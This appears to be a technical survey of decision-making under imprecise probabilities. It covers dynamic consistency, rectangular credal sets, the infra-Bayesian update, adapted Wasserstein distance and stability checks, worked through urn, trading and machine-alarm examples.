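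In Cattaneo's example, the agent learns that *X* is not 2 and can then keep *X* or exchange it for a sure 1.5. Suppose the agent would also receive 1.5 if *X* were 2. The plan to exchange then pays 1.5 in every case. Compared with exchanging, keeping *X* gains 1.5 if *X* is 3 and loses 0.5 if *X* is 1, so the expected advantage of the plan to keep *X* is 1.5*p*₃ − 0.5*p*₁.

If *X* has lower expectation 2.01, the worst distribution has *p*₁ = 0 and *p*₃ = 0.01, and keeping *X* has an advantage of 0.015. If the lower expectation is 1.99, the worst distribution has *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₃ = 0, and the advantage is −0.005.

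| When the agent compares the options | Worst-case advantage of keeping *X* at 2.01 | At 1.99 |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | 0.015 | −0.005 |
| After conditioning on *X* not being 2 | 0.51 | −0.5 |

The choice flips in both rows, but the flip lowers the agent's guaranteed expectation by at most 0.015 when evaluated before the observation. The advantage changes by 0.02, the maximum possible under the margin theorem.

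Both plans give the same payoff when *X* is 2, but the size of that payoff affects which plan the agent chooses. If it is 2 instead of 1.5, the plan to keep *X* has lower expectation 2.01 or 1.99. The plan to exchange has lower expectation 1.5, because under some distribution in the set *X* is certain not to be 2. The agent then plans to keep *X* in both cases. The shared payoff would cancel out under a single distribution, but with a set it affects which distribution is worst for each plan.

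### When the later choice contradicts the plan

An agent is *dynamically inconsistent* if its choice after an observation would differ from the one it had planned for that observation. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) gives an example with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. In the credal set, black has probability 1/3 and red has any probability from 1/4 to 5/12. The agent will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow and, if it is not, will bet 1 on black or red. A yellow ball pays 1 whatever the agent chooses.

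Before the observation, the plan to bet on red wins with probability exactly 2/3, while the plan to bet on black has a lower expectation of 7/12, so the agent plans to bet on red. The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow and conditions every distribution. Black now has a lower probability of 4/9 and red has a lower probability of 3/7, so the agent bets on black.

"Not yellow" has a lower probability of 7/12, so conditioning on it is quite stable and the reversal isn't caused by a jump. Planning and updating can disagree about which option is best even when small errors in the credal set hardly affect either of them.

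Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* describes this as a conflict among three attractive properties that an agent cannot fully combine. The first is dynamic consistency. The second is *consequentialism*, which means that a choice depends only on the remaining uncertainty and the payoffs still available. The third is the freedom to have any attitude to unknown odds, which for a maximin agent means any credal set. An agent who sticks to an advance plan gives up consequentialism, because the payoff for yellow affects its choice after yellow has become impossible. Siniscalchi defends agents who keep consequentialism and accept dynamic inconsistency.

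In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) object that accepting Ellsberg's preferences as rational leads to absurd behaviour, such as avoiding information or reacting to irrelevant sunk costs. Siniscalchi replies in his comment on the paper that an agent can foresee its own later choices and plan around them.

In Siniscalchi's example, the urn has 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow, and the prize is 10. The agent can bet immediately on "red or yellow", which has a lower expectation of 6.67. Or it can wait, collect 10 if the ball is yellow, and otherwise choose between betting on black and betting on red. An agent who waits will choose black, because the lower probability of red is then 0. Waiting therefore amounts to a bet on "black or yellow", which has a lower expectation of 3.33, so the agent bets immediately and forgoes the information. If it could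 commit in advance to choosing red, it would be indifferent between waiting and betting immediately. Siniscalchi concludes that information keeps its value for this agent, and that the agent gives up the information to secure commitment.

A defender of updating can also question whether the loss in the three-value example is small. After learning that *X* is not 2, the agent holds a distribution under which keeping *X* is certain to lose 0.5. The expected loss was only 0.005 in advance because the original distribution gave probability 0.99 to *X* being 2. This reply seems strong if the agent faces the choice once and nothing binds it to the plan. But if the same situation arises many times, 0.005 is the average loss over all occasions, including those on which *X* is 2, and an agent who cares about its total payoff has reason to keep to the plan.

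### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, remove the inconsistency by restricting the credal set. If the agent will learn whether *B* happens, a credal set *C* is *rectangular* when

$$m(B)\,P(\cdot\mid B)+m(B^c)\,Q(\cdot\mid B^c)\in C\quad\text{for all } m,P,Q\in C,$$

where $B^c$ is the event that *B* does not happen. In other words, the agent can take the probability of the observation from one member, and the probabilities that follow each observation from two others, and always obtain another member of the set. With more stages, the same must hold at every stage.

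In a rectangular set, the worst distribution after *B* and the worst distribution after not-*B* combine into a single member of the set. The lower expectation of a plan is therefore the lower expectation of its values after each observation, and the plan that is best before the observation is still best after it. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent who follows maximin at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it conditions every member. They assume that every member gives every event a positive probability.

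Every credal set has a smallest rectangular set that contains it, but replacing the original set with this larger one can discard things the agent knows. In Hanany and Klibanoff's urn, the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 7/12 to 3/4, and the probability of black given "not yellow" ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. The rectangular set contains every combination of the two, so the probability of black ranges from about 0.26 to 0.43, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are black. The lower probability of "red or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 4/7, which is below the 7/12 for "black or yellow". The agent now plans to bet on black and does so, but it no longer has Ellsberg's preference for known odds.

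Epstein and Schneider find the same reversal in a similar urn and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings. They consider dynamic consistency natural when the analyst builds the model one step at a time. For example, a quantity might go up or down by 1 each day, with the probability of a rise lying in the same interval whatever happened before. The set of all distributions that meet this condition is rectangular.

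Making a set rectangular can itself cause a jump. If the lower expectation of Cattaneo's *X* is originally 2.01, the smallest rectangular set contains the distributions that give "not 2" a probability of at least 0.01 and, given "not 2", give 3 a probability of at least 0.505. The lower expectation of *X* over this set is 2.0001. If the original lower expectation is 1.99, the smallest rectangular set is vacuous and the lower expectation of *X* falls to 1. The agent is now consistent, but the jump occurs before the observation instead of after it.

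An analyst who specifies the steps directly avoids this. If two models differ by at most *e*₁ in the credal set for the observation and by at most *e*₂ in each credal set for what follows, the rectangular sets built from them are at most *e*₁ + *e*₂ apart in total variation.

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set and condition only some of its members. In their urn, an agent who would have received 1 for yellow can condition only the distributions that make black no more likely than red, which gives black a probability from 4/9 to 1/2 after "not yellow". An agent who would have received nothing for yellow can condition only those that make black at least as likely as red, which gives a range from 1/2 to 4/7. Neither agent then has a reason to depart from its plan.

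Which members the agent may keep depends on its plan and on the other options it had. If a third option pays 19/36 on both black and red, the agent must restrict the two ranges further, to 4/9–17/36 and 19/36–4/7. These do not overlap, so no single updated set supports both plans. The rule also requires every member of the original set to give the observation positive probability, so it does not cover cases where natural and regular extension are discontinuous.

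Economists have looked for similar compromises in other models. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) derives a condition similar to rectangularity for agents who use a criterion other than maximin. *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2018) proposes a rule that satisfies consequentialism and works by backward induction, but an agent who uses it may care when uncertainty resolves.

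### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism makes the dependence on other branches part of the update. Let *g* be the payoff, between 0 and 1, that the agent would have received at each outcome that the observation has ruled out. For a payoff *f* between 0 and 1, the updated value is

$$\underline{E}(f\mid g,B)=\frac{\underline{E}(1_Bf+1_{B^c}g)-\underline{E}(1_{B^c}g)}{\underline{E}(1_B+1_{B^c}g)-\underline{E}(1_{B^c}g)}.$$

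The first term in the numerator is the lower expectation of the plan that yields *f* if *B* happens and *g* otherwise. The other terms do not depend on *f* and only rescale the result so that a payoff of 0 has value 0 and a payoff of 1 has value 1. As long as the divisor is positive, the agent therefore ranks its options after *B* in the same order as it ranked the corresponding plans in advance. For a single distribution, *g* cancels out and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule.

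In Hanany and Klibanoff's urn, *g* is the payoff for yellow. The table gives the values after the agent learns that the ball is not yellow.

| Update | Bet on black | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning every distribution | 4/9 | 3/7 |
| Infra-Bayesian, yellow would have paid 0 | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| Infra-Bayesian, yellow would have paid 1 | 4/9 | 5/9 |

The divisor determines how stable the update is. If *g* is a constant *c*, the first term of the divisor is *c* plus 1 − *c* times the lower probability of *B*, and the second is *c* times 1 minus the upper probability of *B*. Subtracting gives

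$$(1-c)\,\underline{P}(B)+c\,\overline{P}(B).$$

The divisor is therefore the lower probability of *B* when *g* = 0 and the upper probability when *g* = 1.

If two credal sets are *d* apart in total variation, each lower expectation in the formula differs by at most *d* between them, so the updated value of any payoff between 0 and 1 changes by at most 2*d* divided by the divisor. With *g* = 1, the update is continuous wherever the upper probability of *B* is positive, including at every credal set where natural or regular extension jumps. Any constant *g* above 0 is enough for continuity, but a small *g* makes the bound on the change large relative to *d*.

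To apply this to Cattaneo's example, we rescale *X* to run from 0 to 1. The values 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the sure 1.5 becomes 0.25.

| Payoff *g* if *X* had been 2 | Value of *X* at 2.01 | Value of the sure payment at 2.01 | Value of *X* at 1.99 | Value of the sure payment at 1.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | undefined | undefined |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.971 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
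| 1 | 0.505 | 0.25 | 0.495 | 0.25 |

With *g* = 1, the value of *X* falls only from 0.505 to 0.495, and the agent keeps *X* in both cases. Under ordinary conditioning, the value would fall from 0.505 to 0, because one distribution has probability 0.01 on the lowest value and conditioning scales this up to 1. The infra-Bayesian update leaves the 0.01 unscaled and counts the remaining 0.99 as payoff from the branch that did not occur. That distribution therefore gives *X* a value of 0.99 and is no longer the worst case.

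The same formula works on a continuous scale when a continuous likelihood replaces $1_B$. A sharp event can still cause a discontinuity at its boundary, as in ordinary conditioning.

### What the infra-Bayesian update costs

The result is usually no longer a credal set. Under any credal set, a sure payment of 0.25 has a value of 0.25, but the table lists values of 0.971, 1, 0.495 and 0.5 for it. The agent therefore has to store infradistributions, and it cannot treat its values as prices it would pay for standalone bets.

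The choice also depends on *g*. Two agents with the same credal set, observation and options can choose differently because one of them would have been paid more on a branch that no longer exists. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would presumably count this as an instance of the sensitivity to sunk costs they object to. Nor can an agent set *g* to 1 just to make the choice stable. If *X* = 2 would have paid 0.25, only *g* = 0.25 reproduces the advance ranking. With that value, the choice still flips between 2.01 and 1.99, though the values of the two options stay within 0.03 of each other.

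When the agent has choices on several branches, *g* must come from the best complete plan. In the matching coin example, the agent can take a sure 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 if the coin matches an event *G*, whose probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent would have bet after tails, the whole plan's lower expectation is 0.5 if it bets now and 0.25 if it takes the sure payment. If the agent would have taken the sure payment after tails, the lower expectation is 0.4 if it does the same now and 0.25 if it bets. The update therefore supports always betting or always taking 0.4, whichever plan the agent has adopted. The agent can find that always betting is better only by comparing complete plans in advance.

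Another problem appears when the agent learns which of several models is right. Suppose it gives prior weights to several infradistributions and values a payoff by the weighted average of their values. The update multiplies each infradistribution's weight by its divisor, much as Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the data. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the hypothesis that a coin is fair and to a vacuous set over all sequences of tosses. After any particular sequence of ten tosses, the fair-coin hypothesis has a divisor of 1/1,024 for every constant *g*, while the vacuous set has a divisor of 1 if *g* = 1 and 0 if *g* = 0.

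With *g* = 1, the agent therefore ends up giving 99.9 per cent of the weight to the hypothesis that predicts nothing, even if the sequence looks ordinary for a fair coin. This value of *g* makes the update most stable, but it also makes learning from the data hardest. With *g* = 0, the agent drops that hypothesis after the first toss, but the total divisor is then only about 1/2,000, so the bound allows small errors in the models to have large effects.

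### A signal that reveals a later payoff

Planning in advance removes the division by a small probability, but a difficulty with distance remains when the agent acts on a signal. Suppose a payoff *Z* will be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent first sees a signal and then chooses to receive *Z*, −*Z*, or nothing. In one model, the signal is *e* if *Z* will be 1 and −*e* if *Z* will be −1, for some small positive *e*. In the other, the signal is always 0.

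A model's *law* is the joint distribution of the signal and the payoff. Moving each signal by *e* turns one law into the other, so the Wasserstein-1 distance between them is *e*. But in the first model the agent always knows which way to bet and receives 1, while in the second its best expected payoff is 0. As *e* goes to 0, the laws converge, but the value of betting after the signal stays at 1 and drops to 0 only at the limit.

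The Wasserstein version of the margin theorem does not apply because the best plan changes abruptly with the signal. Under that plan, the agent bets one way on a signal of 0.001 and the other way on −0.001. If the agent's instrument makes the bet change gradually by limiting the stake to 10 times the signal, then a signal of ±0.001 is worth only 0.01 and the discontinuity disappears.

Total variation separates the two laws, but it also separates laws that are equivalent for the agent. For example, if the signal were ±*e* at random, independently of *Z*, the total variation distance from the model with a constant signal would still be 1.

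| Model compared with the constant signal | Total variation | Wasserstein-1 | Adapted Wasserstein | Change in the value of betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal ±*e* reveals *Z* | 1 | *e* | 1 + *e* | 1 |
| Signal ±*e* unrelated to *Z* | 1 | *e* | *e* | 0 |

### Adapted Wasserstein distance

The ordinary Wasserstein distance treats each sequence as a whole. It turns the constant signal into the revealing one by moving 0 to *e* when *Z* is 1 and to −*e* when *Z* is −1, which uses the value of *Z* before *Z* has occurred. The *adapted Wasserstein distance*, also called the nested distance, excludes moves that depend on future values.

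A *coupling* of two laws is a joint distribution of two sequences, *X* and *Y*, in which *X* follows one law and *Y* the other. It is *bicausal* if, at every stage *t*, the first *t* terms of *Y* depend on *X* only through the first *t* terms of *X*, and the same is true with *X* and *Y* exchanged. The ordinary distance is the smallest expected distance between *X* and *Y* over all couplings, and the adapted distance is the smallest over bicausal ones. With two stages, this means

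$$d_{AW}(P,Q)=\min_{\gamma}\,E_\gamma\big[\,|x_1-y_1|+W_1(P_{x_1},Q_{y_1})\,\big],$$

where γ ranges over couplings of the two signals, *W*₁ is the ordinary Wasserstein-1 distance, and $P_{x_1}$ is the distribution of the payoff given the signal *x*₁. With more stages, one applies the formula repeatedly, starting from the last.

In the example, the signals are *e* apart. After the revealing signal, *Z* is certain, and after the constant signal it is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Those two distributions are 1 apart, so the adapted distance is 1 + *e*, which does not go to 0.

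This distance limits how much the value of acting on signals can differ between *P* and *Q*. Suppose that, for any fixed actions, the payoff changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between sequences. An agent who faces *Q* can imitate the best plan for *P*. When it sees a signal *y*₁, it draws an imaginary signal *x*₁ from the bicausal coupling and does what the plan prescribes for *x*₁. It can do this because *x*₁ depends only on what it has already seen. The real and imaginary sequences differ by the adapted distance on average, so the agent's expected payoff falls short of the original plan's under *P* by at most *L* times that distance. The same argument works with *P* and *Q* exchanged, so the best achievable expectations differ by at most *L* times the adapted distance.

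Economists had encountered the problem earlier. Martin Hellwig's *Sequential decisions under uncertainty and the maximum theorem* (1996) defines a notion of convergence that accounts for what the agent knows at each decision date. It requires convergence of the joint distribution of the history so far and the agent's prediction of the future given that history. Hellwig showed that Berge's maximum theorem then applies to sequential decisions. That theorem gives conditions under which the value of the best choice is continuous and the set of best choices is upper semicontinuous.

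*All Adapted Topologies are Equal* (Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for a fixed finite number of stages and bounded distances, Hellwig's convergence is equivalent to convergence in the adapted Wasserstein distance and to several notions that probabilists had developed independently. In an *optimal stopping problem*, the agent watches a process and decides only when to stop. Hellwig's convergence is the weakest notion under which the value of every such problem with bounded, continuous payoffs is continuous, so no weaker notion can guarantee stability even for this simple kind of staged decision. *The Wasserstein Space of Stochastic Processes in Continuous Time* (2025) extends Hellwig's convergence and the related notions to processes that run continuously.

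### Trading on a slightly wrong model

*Adapted Wasserstein Distances and Stability in Mathematical Finance* (Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues, 2019) applies a version of the distance to trading. Its counterexample for the ordinary distance is a market in which the price first moves to 1/*n* or −1/*n*. From 1/*n* it goes to 1 or 0, and from −1/*n* it goes to 0 or −1, all with equal probability. Neither this market nor its limit offers a riskless profit. But a trader who buys one unit after a rise, or shorts one after a fall, expects to gain 1/2 − 1/*n*. In the limit, the first move is always 0 and no strategy has a positive expected gain.

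They prove that if a trader's position never exceeds *k* units, and the utility function meets a condition on its steepness, the highest expected utility changes by at most a constant times the adapted distance. They also study a trader who has promised a payment that depends on the price path, and who trades to cover it. The payment changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between price paths. If a strategy always covers the payment under *P*, then under *Q* some strategy that starts with the same money has an expected shortfall of at most 6(*k* + *L*) times the adapted distance.

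That strategy may have to differ from the original one, as it would for a trader who soon notices that the model was wrong and adjusts. A trader who keeps to the original strategy has a weaker guarantee, which includes an additional error term and holds only if the position responds gradually to the price. This limits how far a plan can protect an agent from errors in the model. Even when the comparison of plans is stable, a particular plan can do badly if it reacts sharply to signals that the model describes slightly wrongly.

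The limit on positions is necessary. Suppose a price rises by ε with probability 1 − ε and falls by ε otherwise. As ε goes to 0, this distribution converges to a constant price in all of these distances. For any small positive ε, a trader with no limit can make its expected gain arbitrarily large by holding enough units, but at a constant price it can gain nothing. The cost of covering a payment with certainty is also unstable, even with one stage, because it depends on which outcomes are possible at all. An outcome with probability 10⁻⁹ counts as much as any other, as it does in the jumps under regular extension.

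Estimating a law from data needs care for the same reason. If an analyst simulates 1,000 sequences from a continuous model, no two will have the same signal. Each signal then determines everything that follows it in the simulated law, so an agent who optimises under that law appears to have perfect foresight. The analyst can reduce this error by grouping similar signals before estimating what comes after them.

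### Sets of laws

Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues prove these stability theorems for single laws. For sets, they suggest measuring model uncertainty with a small ball around a reference law in the adapted distance, and they mention that Glanzer, Pflug and Pichler price claims over such a set.

With finitely many signals, payoffs and options, the bound for single laws extends to credal sets. Because a credal set is convex and the agent can randomise, a minimax theorem applies, so the lower expectation of the best plan equals the lowest value of *V*(*P*) over the set, where *V*(*P*) is what an agent who knew the law *P* could achieve. Changing the law changes *V*(*P*) by at most *L* times the adapted distance between the old and new laws. Changing the set therefore changes the best plan's lower expectation by at most *L* times the Hausdorff distance between the old and new sets, measured with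 the adapted distance between laws. This bound covers advance planning, but not an agent who conditions the set after the signal and then applies maximin, since that agent may abandon the plan.

Convexity matters more here than under the other distances. Suppose one set contains two laws under which the signal is always 0. One gives probability 1 to the payoff *Z* being 1, and the other gives probability 1 to its being −1. A second set also contains two laws. Under one, the signal is *e* and the payoff is 1 with certainty, and under the other, the signal is −*e* and the payoff is −1 with certainty. Each law in one set is *e* away from its counterpart in the other, even in the adapted distance, because under any single law there is nothing left to learn. But under the second set the agent can infer from the signal which law is right. Betting on the sign of the signal therefore guarantees 1,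 whereas no plan guarantees more than 0 under the first set.

The equal-weight average of the first two laws is the model with the constant signal, and it lies 1 + *e* away from every average of the other two. Taking the convex hull is therefore discontinuous in the adapted distance, although it never increases the other distances. An analyst who compares only the original candidate laws, such as the forecasts of several experts, can miss a large change in the value of planning.

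Compactness can also fail. As *n* grows, the laws with revealing signals of ±1/*n* get closer and closer to one another in the adapted distance, but they have no limit. The only candidate is the model with the constant signal, which stays more than 1 away. *Compactness in Adapted Weak Topologies* (2019) characterises the sets of laws in which every sequence has a convergent subsequence. The proofs that intersection and pullback are upper semicontinuous rely on compactness, and a credal set that is compact under weak convergence may not be compact in the adapted sense. Those proofs therefore do not automatically carry over to decisions in stages.

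## Checking a particular model for instability

An analyst with a finished model can combine the bounds for updating and for choosing into one test, which gives an error size below which the decision cannot change. Some stable models also fail this test, so an analyst whose model fails should look for the worst error directly.

Suppose an alarm sounds on a machine and the operator must decide whether to shut the machine down. The prior probability of a fault is between 0 and *h*. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a fault, and with a probability between *f* and 0.1 if there isn't. Continuing costs 100 if there is a fault and nothing otherwise, while shutting down always costs 20. An operator who follows maximin picks the option with the lower worst-case expected cost, and so shuts down if the upper probability of a fault exceeds 0.2.

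If *f* = 0, for any *h* above 0 the credal set contains a distribution under which only faults set off the alarm. The upper probability of a fault after an alarm is therefore 1, and the operator shuts down even if *h* is one in a billion. If *h* is 0, regular extension gives a fault probability of 0 and the operator continues.

### A condition that guarantees the choice

The analyst first fixes a distance and the largest tolerable error *r*. The four outcomes here (fault or no fault, each with or without an alarm) are equally far apart, so total variation is suitable. If *h* is wrong by at most *e*₁ and *f* by at most *e*₂, the credal set is wrong by at most *e*₁ + *e*₂. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, advises also fixing the decision rule before seeing any results, because different rules address different questions.

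Next, the analyst calculates the lower probability of the observation, which is the smallest probability of an alarm that the judgements allow. Each judgement about the alarm is a linear constraint on the four unknown probabilities. For example, "at least *f* without a fault" means that the probability of a false alarm is at least *f* times the probability of no fault. Minimising the probability of an alarm under these constraints is a linear program, which standard software solves. If the judgements might contradict one another, the analyst should check that first. *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, by Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig, gives methods for doing so.

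The upper probability of a fault after an alarm is the maximum of a ratio. *Constraint Propagation with Imprecise Conditional Probabilities* (2013) reduces such problems to two ordinary linear programs, one for each bound. One way is to rescale the unknowns so that the probabilities of the outcomes with an alarm add up to 1. The number of unknowns doubles with every yes-or-no proposition in the model, so 20 propositions require more than a million. When the lower probability of the alarm is 0, the rescaled program returns the regular extension without warning, so the analyst needs to compute that lower probability separately.

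Let *m* be the decision margin after the observation *B*, and *R* the largest range among the options' payoffs. Conditioning turns an error of *r* into one of at most *r* divided by the lower probability of *B*. By the margin theorem, the choice cannot change if

$$m>\frac{2Rr}{\underline{P}(B)}.$$

When *h* = 0.001 and *f* = 0.01, the lower probability of an alarm is 0.01, and the upper probability of a fault after an alarm is 0.0009/0.01089, or about 0.083. The worst expected cost of continuing is 8.3, so the operator continues, with a margin of 11.7 over shutting down. Since *R* is 100, the condition holds for any error below 0.00059. Shutting down has a fixed cost, so the factor of 2 is unnecessary, and errors up to 0.0011 are safe.

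If *f* is estimated from a trial with 100 false alarms in 10,000 periods without a fault, its standard error is about 0.001. An error of that size fails the general condition but passes the version for a fixed cost, while an error twice as large fails both.

### When the set is an intersection

If the analyst obtained the credal set by combining reports, errors in the reports may grow before the alarm sounds. Suppose *f* is unknown, so the analyst sets it to 0, but a logbook shows that the overall probability of an alarm is at least 0.02. Intersecting the two sets raises the lower probability of an alarm from 0 to 0.02. With *h* = 0.001, the upper probability of a fault after an alarm falls from 1 to 0.045, and the operator continues with a margin of 15.5.

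The stability of the intersection depends on how much room there is around a common member, which the analyst can find by computing the largest ball inside a set. In an exercise from his course *Discrete optimization* (2019), Eisenbrand gives a linear program for the Euclidean ball. A ball of radius *r* fits inside a flat-sided body if its centre is at least *r* from every bounding plane, so the program maximises *r* subject to this condition. Skaf (2005) provides short computer code for the same problem. For total variation, the analyst divides the slack in each constraint by the range of its coefficients instead of their Euclidean length.

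The logbook constraint has coefficient 1 on the two outcomes with an alarm and 0 on the others, so its range is 1. In the first set, the probability of an alarm can be as high as 0.1008, which leaves room of 0.0808. Errors of *r* in both sets therefore move the intersection by at most (1 + 2/0.0808)*r*, or about 26*r*, by the bound for intersections in which one set has room around a member of the other. With 26*r* in place of *r*, the condition guarantees the choice for errors up to about 0.00006.

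The true limit is about 0.0026, roughly forty times larger, because the bounds for intersecting, conditioning and choosing each allow for a worst case, and one error cannot produce all three at once.

### Finding the smallest change that matters

When one option has a fixed cost, a single linear program gives a sharper answer. Let *g* be the advantage of continuing over shutting down if the alarm sounds, and 0 if it doesn't. With an alarm, *g* is −80 if there is a fault and 20 if there isn't. If the alarm has positive lower probability, the operator continues exactly when the lower expectation of *g* is positive. This applies what *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* calls the generalised Bayes rule.

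The range of *g* is 100, so an error of *r* changes its lower expectation by at most 100*r*. For *h* = 0.001 and *f* = 0.01, the lower expectation is 0.128, so no error below 0.00128 can reverse the choice. An error of 0.00128 is enough to reverse it if it moves that much probability from false alarms to detected faults. The same calculation works when the lower expectation is below 0 and the operator shuts down.

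| *h* | *f* | Choice after an alarm | Margin | Smallest error that can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | Continue | 11.7 | 0.00128 |
| 0.001 | 0 | Shut down | 80 | 0.00072 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | Shut down | 80 | 0.00000072 |
| 0 | 0 | Continue (regular extension) | 20 | 0 |

The last row shows the jump, where the margin is large but an arbitrarily small error can reverse the choice. At an ordinary tie, the margin and the error needed to reverse the choice would both be 0. In the second row, the sufficient condition fails because the lower probability of an alarm is 0, although it takes an error of 0.00072 to change the decision. In the third row, the operator would need to know the probability of a fault to within less than one in a million.

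If neither option has a fixed cost, the analyst can compare each with a sure payment *c* and choose the *c* that keeps one option above it and the other below it for as large an error as possible.

The analyst may be able to rule out the error that is smallest in total variation. In the first row, that error adds real faults, which cannot result from a mistake about false alarms. If *h* is correct, *f* must fall from 0.01 to 0.0036 to reverse the choice, a drop of more than six standard errors in the trial above. If *f* is correct, *h* must rise to 0.0028. But if both are wrong, an *f* of 0.006 and an *h* of 0.0017 are enough. Testing one number at a time would therefore suggest that the model can tolerate errors of a factor of 2.8, although a factor of 1.7 in each can reverse the choice.

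Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, automate this kind of search in models with a single distribution. In their network for a possible fire in a building, the probability that somebody tampered with the alarm is 2.87 per cent, given smoke and people leaving. They look for changes that would reduce this to 1 per cent. Changing several entries together in the alarm's table of probabilities does so, but changing any single entry does not, so testing one entry at a time could wrongly suggest that the table is irrelevant.

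Chan and Darwiche measure the size of a change by Hilbert's projective distance, which compares probabilities by their ratios. A change of size *d* multiplies the odds of any event by at most *e*ᵈ, before or after any observation, however improbable the observation is. For *h* = 0.001 and *f* = 0.01, the highest odds of a fault after an alarm are 0.09 and the operator shuts down at 0.25, so errors that change the odds by less than a factor of 2.77 won't change the operator's choice. Under this distance, *f* = 0 is infinitely far from every positive *f*. The distance therefore suits an analyst who knows which probabilities are exactly zero, but an analyst who doesn't know can miss the jump by using it.

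A worst-case search can also test a conclusion instead of a decision. *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2020) calls the most probable explanation of some evidence robust if it is more probable than every other explanation under every distribution in the set. The test finds the largest ratio of another explanation's probability to that of the most probable one, and checks that it is below 1. For the operator, the corresponding limit on the ratio of the probability of a fault to that of no fault is 1/4, because a missed fault costs more than an unnecessary shutdown.

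### Four answers to the same alarm

The value of *h* at which the operator starts shutting down after an alarm depends on both the model and the method.

| Model and method | Operator shuts down if *h* is above |
|---|---|
| *f* = 0, regular extension | 0 |
| *f* = 0, alpha-cut rule with α = 0.1 | 0.0023 |
| *f* = 0.01, conditioning | 0.0028 |
| *f* = 0, planning in advance | 0.027 |

For conditioning with a positive *f*, the upper probability of a fault reaches 0.2 when

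$$\frac{0.9h}{0.9h+f(1-h)}=0.2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\frac{f}{3.6+f}.$$

With *f* = 0.01, the threshold is 0.00277. Halving *f* roughly halves the threshold, so when *h* is near 0.003, setting *f* to 0.01 because it is a round number largely determines the decision.

Under Cattaneo's alpha-cut rule with α = 0.1, the operator drops the distributions that gave the alarm less than a tenth of its upper probability. The upper probability of an alarm is 0.1 + 0.8*h*, so the remaining distributions give it a probability of at least 0.01 + 0.08*h*. The upper probability of a fault is then 0.9*h*/(0.01 + 0.08*h*), which reaches 0.2 at *h* = 0.00226. This is close to the result for *f* = 0.01 because both methods keep the probability of an alarm from falling below about 0.01. With α = 0.01, that value of *h* would be about 0.00022. The operator needs a reason for the choice of α, just as for *f*.

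An operator who plans in advance compares expected costs before any alarm. Always continuing costs at most 100*h*. Shutting down only after an alarm costs 20 for each alarm and 100 for each fault that the alarm misses, so its highest expected cost is

$$20\,(0.9h+0.1(1-h))+100\,(0.1h)=2+26h.$$

The two costs are equal at *h* = 2/74, or about 0.027. The value of *f* doesn't affect this threshold, because the worst case for shutting down is the highest rate of false alarms. An operator who conditions and is certain that this rate is 0.1 has the same threshold.

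The disagreement is largest for *h* between about 0.003 and 0.027. At *h* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.01, an operator who conditions after the alarm gives a fault a probability of up to 0.48 and shuts down. An operator who planned in advance ignores the alarm, because the expected loss from ignoring alarms is at most 1, while the expected loss from responding to them could be 2.26. If faults have probability 0.01 and the true rate of false alarms is also 0.01, responding has an expected loss of about 0.48, less than half that of ignoring alarms. If the true rate of false alarms is instead 0.1, the expected loss from responding is more than twice that of ignoring them.

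As in the three-value example, a company with many such machines has a reason to plan in advance, while an operator who faces a single alarm has a reason to condition on it. A better estimate of the false-alarm rate could make them agree, but more precise arithmetic cannot determine which of them is right.

The operator could also inspect the machine first. Suppose an inspection shows for certain whether there is a fault. If the probability of a fault is π, the inspection saves 80π on average when π is at most 0.2, and 20(1 − π) when it is higher. With *h* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.01, π ranges from 0 to 0.48, so the saving ranges from 0 to 16. The saving is largest at π = 0.2, so an analyst who checked only the two ends of the range of π would find a maximum of 10.5. Iskandar proves that when finitely many distributions generate the credal set, the lowest value of perfect information occurs at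 one of them, but finding the highest may require a further linear program. For an operator who uses maximin, the inspection reduces the worst expected cost from 20 to 9.5, so it is worth buying at any price below 10.5.

### Numerical tests

For models too complicated for these calculations, Caprio and colleagues propose a numerical check in *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* The analyst changes the model's parameters slightly, recomputes the updated set, and uses a sample of distributions to estimate the Hausdorff distance between the old and new results. If the distance does not shrink as the changes get smaller, the update is probably discontinuous.

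The check can reveal a jump but cannot rule one out. In the alarm model, the update jumps only at the single point *h* = *f* = 0. An analyst who starts from *h* = 0.001 and *f* = 0 and makes ever smaller random changes will see ever smaller effects, and those changes have probability zero of landing exactly on the jump. An analyst who starts at the jump will still miss it if they change only *f*, because the probability of a fault after an alarm stays at 0 as long as *h* is 0.

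Sampling distributions from a credal set adds another error. Suppose *h* is 0.00001, *f* is 0, and the analyst draws 1,000 distributions by choosing the probability of a fault and the rate of false alarms uniformly from their ranges. The true upper probability of a fault after an alarm is 1. But each draw has only about a 0.00018 chance of putting that probability above 0.2, so about 84 per cent of such samples contain no distribution under which shutting down is the better choice.

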